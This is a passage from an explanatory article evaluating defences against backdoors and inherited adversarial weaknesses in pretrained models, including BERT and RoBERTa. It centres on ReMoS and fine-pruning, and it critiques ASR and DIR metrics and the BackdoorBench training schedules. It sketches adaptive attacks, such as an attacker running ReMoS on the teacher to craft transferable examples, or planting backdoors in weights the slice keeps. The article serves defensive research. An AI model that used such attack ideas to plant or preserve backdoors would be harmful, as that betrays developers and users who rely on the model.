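| ResNet18, corner patch | 67.2%, 99.9% | 56.3%, 21.6% | 63.3%, 50.8% | 70.1%, 0.0% |
| ResNet18, light pattern | 68.2%, 100% | 54.7%, 3.0% | 63.7%, 97.3% | 69.6%, 97.0% |

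Fine-tuning nearly removed the light pattern from ResNet18, but accuracy fell by more than 13 points. On ResNet50, fine-tuning had almost no effect on the pattern. Lee and colleagues suggest that this pattern is hard to remove because it occurs mainly in certain classes, so the network also uses it to recognise them. The older Blend backdoor resisted fine-tuning and fine-pruning just as well, so the new backdoors differ from it in surviving distillation.

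CLP removed the corner-patch backdoor from both networks, and accuracy rose. Some of the rise may come from clean images that match the patch and get their correct labels again. But an accuracy of 78.4% is higher than that of a ResNet50 without a backdoor, so the repair tests may have used different test images. Lee and colleagues tried several pruning thresholds and reported the best result that kept accuracy acceptable. A developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't choose the threshold that way.

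Even so, the result suggests that a backdoor in busy channels can be detected by its large weights. ReMoS also considers weight size, but it would probably keep a large weight that is often used for clean images.

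## How removal and lost accuracy are measured

To compare these methods, a developer needs to measure how much of the defect remains after each repair and how much accuracy the model loses. Researchers calculate both in different ways, and the choice can change which method looks best.

### One student, two scores

Suppose an attacker's trigger is meant to make a model label any picture "horse", and we stamp it on 1,000 pictures that don't show horses. Two student models label them as follows.

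| | "Horse" | Another wrong label | Correct label | ASR | DIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student A | 100 | 30 | 870 | 10% | 13% |
| Student B | 20 | 480 | 500 | 2% | 50% |

Student B looks safer by attack success rate (ASR) and much worse by defect inheritance rate (DIR), because DIR also counts wrong labels other than the attacker's. The right score depends on how the model will be used. An attacker who wants to log in as a particular person needs the model to output that person's label, so ASR measures the danger. DIR is the better measure for a car that has to recognise a stop sign, because any wrong answer is dangerous.

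A repair can also reach a low ASR by destroying the model's accuracy, since a network that no longer recognises anything rarely outputs the attacker's label. An early version of Xu and colleagues' code for adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) produced models with 10% accuracy on ten classes, which is chance level, and these models passed the test for successful removal. The researchers now also require a repaired image model to stay within 20 points of its earlier accuracy.

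A model without a backdoor can still have an ASR above zero. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines ASR only over images that don't already belong to the attacker's class. If a test with ten equally common classes included those images, a model that classified every image correctly would have an ASR of 10%. Even without those images, models sometimes misclassify others into the attacker's class. The nearly unpoisoned models that Xu and colleagues accepted as clean had ASRs between 0.6% and 4.5%.

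The choice of test images matters more for DIR. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced ReMoS, say that the malicious set consists of "generated misclassified samples" from the developer's dataset, but they don't say which model must misclassify them. It can't be the fine-tuned student, because its DIR would then be 100%. The description of the code Zhang released lists the figures the code reproduces but gives no rule for choosing images. The published DIRs are consistent with testing each student only on images it normally gets right, but neither the paper nor the code's description confirms this.

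The rule can change the result a good deal. Let e be a student's error rate on ordinary images and d its DIR on the images it normally gets right. If the images it already gets wrong stay wrong under attack, its DIR over all images is

DIR_all = e + (1 − e) · d

For example, a fine-tuned student might have e = 20% and d = 60%, and a sliced one e = 22% and d = 15%. If the DIR counts only the images each model normally gets right, it falls from 60% to 15%, a ratio of 0.25. If it counts all images, it falls from 68% to 33.7%, a ratio of 0.50. The same slicing therefore removes three quarters of the inherited errors by the first measure and half by the second.

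If each student is tested only on the images it normally classifies correctly, a less accurate student gets fewer and probably easier images. A fairer comparison would score all the students on the images they all normally classify correctly, and report their ordinary error rates too.

### What an average ratio hides

Relative DIR is the average ratio of a method's DIR to that of ordinary fine-tuning. It doesn't show the absolute rates, so a ratio of 0.5 could mean a fall from 100% to 50% or from 2% to 1%. The average over tasks can also be low while one student remains almost unprotected. For text backdoors planted by editing weights, the ReMoS average of 0.39 includes a RoBERTa student with a ratio of 0.89, which still misclassified 85.91% of triggered reviews.

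The relative accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report has a similar weakness. In one test with RoBERTa, accuracy fell from 94.19% to 91.17%, so the error rate rose by about half, from 5.81% to 8.83%. The ratio of the two accuracies is still 0.97, which looks like almost no loss.

Even a low DIR may not stop someone who can try repeatedly. If each malicious input succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

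1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 65% after ten attempts. Real attempts with the same trigger are probably not independent, since a student that ignores the trigger on one image is likely to ignore it on similar ones. But a DIR of 10% is an average over images, and an attacker is free to search for the images on which it works.

### Attacks chosen before the defence

All these scores measure a defence against particular attacks. Zhang and colleagues took their attacks from papers that predate ReMoS. A high score proves that a defence fails, but a defence with a low score has only been shown to stop the attacks tested.

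The attacker in the ReMoS case has the teacher and knows roughly what the student is for, so she could mount a better attack. She could collect a dataset for a similar task, run ReMoS on the teacher, fine-tune the result, and compute adversarial examples on her own student instead of on the teacher. Her student and the real one would both keep most of the teacher's weights, and probably much the same ones, so her examples would exploit weaknesses in the part of the teacher that ReMoS copies. As far as I know, nobody has published such a test, so the 75% reduction in inherited adversarial errors holds for attackers who don't do this. Attackers can also adapt their backdoors, for instance by matching gradients.

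*Secure Transfer Learning* describes a harder case, in which one supplier provides both the pretrained encoder and the student's training data and puts the same trigger in both. Cleaning only the encoder may achieve nothing, because the student learns the backdoor again from the data. The ReMoS threat model excludes this case by assuming that the developer can trust her dataset. That is reasonable if she collected the data herself, but much less so if she downloaded it from the same place as the model.

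### What the repair costs a clean model

Papers on backdoor repair usually measure lost accuracy by testing the backdoored model before and after the repair. But fine-tuning or pruning on a small dataset can lower the accuracy of any model, with or without a backdoor. In their preprint, Xu and colleagues control for this by training a second model, which they call the never-poisoned twin, with the same data, settings and random seed but without the poison. They then apply the same repair to the twin and record how much accuracy it loses.

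Xu and colleagues run most of their tests with BackdoorBench, a public toolkit and leaderboard for backdoor attacks and defences. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twin has up to ten poisoned images among its 50,000. They use the twin only if its attack success rate (ASR) stays below 5%.

One example is NAD, a repair that fine-tunes a copy of the model and then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention maps. The accuracies below are calculated from the twin's starting accuracy, the 2.06-point gap between the two models, and the accuracy losses that Xu and colleagues report, averaged over eleven runs with a small-patch backdoor (BadNets).

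| | Before NAD | After NAD | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored model | 91.65% | 89.55% | 2.10 |
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71% | 93.38% | 0.33 |

Subtracting the twin's loss gives 2.10 − 0.33 = 1.77 points.

Xu and colleagues warn against attributing the 1.77 points to the removal of the backdoor. The poisoning had already lowered the model's accuracy by 2.06 points before any repair, and a model that starts lower may gain or lose more for that reason alone. To check, they lowered the accuracy of clean models in two other ways, by adding wrong labels and by withholding training data. The same repairs then produced remainders of opposite sign, although there was no backdoor to remove. The twin's own loss is more reliable because it doesn't involve comparing models with different starting accuracies.

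Here are the losses for seven of the eight defences in the same tests. A negative loss is a gain. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger and trains the model to ignore it if it looks suspicious. I-BAU alternates between finding a disturbance that causes the model to make errors and training the model to resist it.

| Defence | Loss, backdoored model | Loss, clean twin | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
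| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

These seven methods lowered the clean twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points. The eighth, anti-backdoor learning (ABL), lowered it by 33.2 points, which Xu and colleagues treat as a failure of the method rather than as a tradeoff.

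Fine-pruning seems free if we look only at the backdoored model, but it costs a clean one about a point. SAU costs a clean model almost twice as much as a backdoored one. Most developers don't know whether their model has a backdoor, so they need both columns. If the chance of a backdoor is p, the expected loss is

(1 − p) · (loss of the clean twin) + p · (loss of the backdoored model)

At p = 10%, the expected loss is 2.57 points for SAU and 0.51 for NAD. SAU has the lower loss in the usual comparison, which includes only backdoored models, but its expected loss is lower than NAD's only if p is above about 77%.

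The ANP row is too favourable because BackdoorBench picks ANP's pruning threshold using the attack success rate (ASR) on test images, which a real defender can't measure without the trigger. With a rule that doesn't use the ASR, the twin's accuracy loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

The accuracy lost also depends heavily on how much clean, trusted data the defender has. On models with no backdoor, fine-pruning lost 3.79 points of accuracy when the defender had 1% of the training data and 0.28 points when she had all of it. This gap is larger than the gap between most of the defences in the table, so we can't compare accuracy losses from papers that used different amounts of clean data. Someone building a student usually has little data, so the loss measured with little data is the one that matters to her.

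Xu and colleagues checked six papers that introduced well-known defences or the benchmark. None reported how much accuracy a model that was never poisoned loses when a defence is applied to it.

### When a repair seems to raise accuracy

Some published repairs appear to improve accuracy, and Xu and colleagues traced one cause to a learning-rate setting in BackdoorBench. Most training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, which usually makes the model more accurate. For three of its sixteen attacks, BackdoorBench schedules the first reduction after 100 passes through the data, but training stops at 100 passes. The learning rate therefore never falls, and the attacked model remains undertrained.

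Fine-tuning such a model partly finishes its training, which raises its accuracy. To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues swapped the training schedules of two attacks and changed nothing else. WaNet, which slightly warps the image, normally uses the faulty schedule, while BadNets uses the working one. The table shows how the swap affected never-poisoned twins, with accuracy losses averaged over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

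| Attack recipe | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before repair | Average loss from repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WaNet | never falls | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet | falls | 94.18% | 0.78 |
| BadNets | falls | 93.71% | 0.50 |
| BadNets | never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 |

Whether accuracy fell or rose followed the schedule in 131 of 132 results. The twins had no working backdoor, so removing one can't explain the gains.

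BackdoorBench's combined score makes the problem harder to see. It is

½ · [ max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in accuracy) + 1 ]

so any gain in accuracy counts as zero, and the undertrained models don't stand out. The formula also gives a point of accuracy the same value as a point of ASR. A repair that cuts ASR from 99% to 2% and loses four points of accuracy scores 0.965, and so does one that leaves an ASR of 6% and loses none. There is no reason to think that every developer would be indifferent between them.

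The error has had a limited effect on published research. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and cite BackdoorBench, and found two whose claims of no lost accuracy depend decisively on the undertrained models. One of these, TSBD, reported an average accuracy of 91.34% before repair and 91.70% after. When Xu and colleagues reran its code on WaNet's never-poisoned twins, accuracy rose by 1.11 points with the faulty schedule and fell by 2.59 with the working one. Rankings of defences against the same attack change little, because all the defences start from the same model. Fine-tuning does help a developer whose model really is undertrained, but the gain doesn't come from removing a backdoor.

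The same caution applies to the small gains reported earlier for other repairs. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, for example, average accuracy rose by 0.6 points after fine-pruning. Without a clean twin, we can't tell whether accuracy rose because those models hadn't finished training.

### The same repair on differently trained models

Removal results are no more stable across set-ups than accuracy loss. If we count an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% or less as removal, fine-tuning removed the BadNets backdoor in 11 of 11 runs in BackdoorBench, but in only 1 of 8 in Xu and colleagues' own set-up. The repair used the same learning rate, number of passes and share of clean data in both. The average remaining ASR was 1.5% in BackdoorBench and 36.9% in Xu and colleagues' set-up.

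One difference is the attacker's training recipe, which is 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.01 in BackdoorBench and 40 passes at 0.1 in the other set-up. When Xu and colleagues used BackdoorBench's recipe in their own code, fine-tuning left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2%. When they copied only the learning rate and kept the 40 passes, fine-tuning removed the backdoor in one run of three. They don't name a cause, because the recipes also produce backdoors of different strength, and three runs are too few to separate the effect of the recipe from that of backdoor strength.

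How hard the defender trains matters too. In a larger set of fourteen runs, they fine-tuned with three different learning rates.

| Learning rate for the repair | Runs in which the backdoor was gone | Average remaining ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0 of 14 | 85.6% |
| 0.02 | 1 of 14 | 61.3% |
| 0.05 | 14 of 14 | 1.8% |

At the highest rate, fine-tuning lowered a clean twin's accuracy by an average of 4.36 points over eight of these runs. So fine-tuning can either remove a backdoor or leave it in place, even with the same network and trigger. This may explain some of the disagreement between papers described earlier, such as the ASRs of 1.17% and 100% after fine-pruning.

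The study's image experiments all use small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and a few convolutional networks, mainly versions of ResNet18. The reversed sign appeared again on a different network and in a second toolkit, but Xu and colleagues had also written down more exact predictions in advance, and several of these failed. They also repair models that keep the same classes, so we can't use their figures to estimate how much accuracy ReMoS or any other way of building a student would lose, though their method of measurement carries over better.

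### A clean twin for partial retraining

For a student, the control would need two copies of the teacher, one with a backdoor and one without. The developer would fine-tune each copy both in the ordinary way and with ReMoS, giving four students. Slicing the clean teacher shows how much accuracy every user of ReMoS loses, whether or not her teacher has a backdoor.

ReMoS is less exposed to the undertraining problem because Zhang and colleagues compare it with a fine-tuned student, not with the teacher before fine-tuning. Both students therefore have a chance to make up for any undertraining in the teacher.

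Their tables also allow a rough version of the comparison. The adversarial tests used a teacher that nobody had tampered with, and the backdoor tests used the same kind of model with a backdoor added. The next table shows how many points of accuracy ReMoS lost relative to fine-tuning when the developer's data were short film reviews from SST-2. The backdoor column averages four tests.

| Model | Loss, untampered teacher | Loss, backdoored teacher |
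| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| RoBERTa | 2.3 | 2.7 |

For RoBERTa, nearly all of the accuracy loss also occurs when the teacher has no backdoor, so slicing itself seems to be responsible. For BERT, most of the loss occurs only when the teacher has a backdoor. However, the figures for untampered teachers are single results, so a difference of about a point could be chance.

### Accuracy against remaining defects

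We also need more than one pair of accuracy and DIR values to judge whether ReMoS resets the right amount. Let r be the share of the teacher's weights that the developer resets, A(r) the student's clean accuracy and D(r) its remaining DIR. Plotting A(r) against D(r) for many values of r gives a curve that runs from ordinary fine-tuning (r = 0) to training from random weights (r = 1). The curve shows how much of the defect disappears before accuracy starts to fall steeply.

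For adversarial examples on ResNet50, the published results give three points. The share for ReMoS comes from a later rerun of the public code.

| Share reset | Accuracy relative to fine-tuning | Relative DIR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (fine-tuning) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| about 3% (ReMoS) | about 0.98 or higher | 0.22 |
| 100% (random weights) | 0.58, averaged over tasks | the lowest of any method |

Resetting the first 3% removes most of the inherited errors and loses little accuracy, which is encouraging. But Zhang and colleagues report no sweep over slice sizes and no results between 3% and 100%, so we don't know whether resetting 10% would lower the DIR further with a similar loss of accuracy, or whether 1% would have been enough. Results for the competing method mentioned earlier suggest there may be room to reset more.

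In Xu and colleagues' fine-pruning tests, pruning 20% of the channels removed the backdoor in 10 of 14 runs and left an average ASR of 6.2%. Pruning 30% removed it in all 14 and left an average ASR of 1.6%. Pruning 40% lowered the ASR only slightly further, to 1.4%, but it raised the clean twin's average accuracy loss from 1.99 to 3.31 points in eight of these runs. The best place to stop in these tests is therefore near 30%, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can see only the falling accuracy, not where the ASR levels off.

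The location of the pruned channels can matter more than their number. Xu and colleagues pruned 10% to 95% of the channels in only the last convolutional layer, as the original fine-pruning method does, and the backdoor remained in all 88 tests on their own models. The same kind of pruning worked on models backdoored with BackdoorBench's recipe. The results of a sweep over r therefore apply only to the method of choosing weights and the method of planting the backdoor used in that sweep.

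A sweep could also include the random-reset baseline that the ReMoS experiments lack. Resetting the same number of weights in each layer as ReMoS does, but choosing them at random, would produce a second curve that meets the ReMoS curve at both ends. If ReMoS picks the right weights, its curve should show fewer defects at the same accuracy everywhere in between.

### What a convincing test would report

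The evidence for partial retraining would be much stronger if a study reported the following:

- Results from several independently trained teachers and students, with their spread. In BackdoorBench, 3 of 11 attempts to plant the WaNet backdoor gave an ASR between 37% and 75% before any repair, compared with at least 94% in the others. A study with a single run has a better than one in four chance of testing a poorly planted backdoor.
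- The clean-data budget, with results for at least one small budget, and slice sizes chosen without looking at the DIR or ASR. Otherwise the test assumes knowledge that the developer doesn't have.
- The same method applied to a clean teacher. This gives the cost to developers whose teacher was never tampered with, and the rate of ordinary mistakes to compare with the DIR and ASR.
- Ordinary fine-tuning and training from random weights as end points, each with enough training to reach its best accuracy, and several slice sizes between them. The study should also include random resets of the same size and a version that holds the reset weights at zero.
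- DIR and ASR for each task, on images that all the students normally classify correctly, with the worst case beside the average.
- Attacks designed by someone who knows the method. For adversarial examples, this means computing them on a second student built in the same way. For backdoors, it means planting them in weights that the slice is likely to keep.
- Attacks computed directly on the student, with full access to its weights. ReMoS aims only at weaknesses shared with the teacher, so failing this test wouldn't refute its claims, but a developer needs the result if attackers could get hold of her model.
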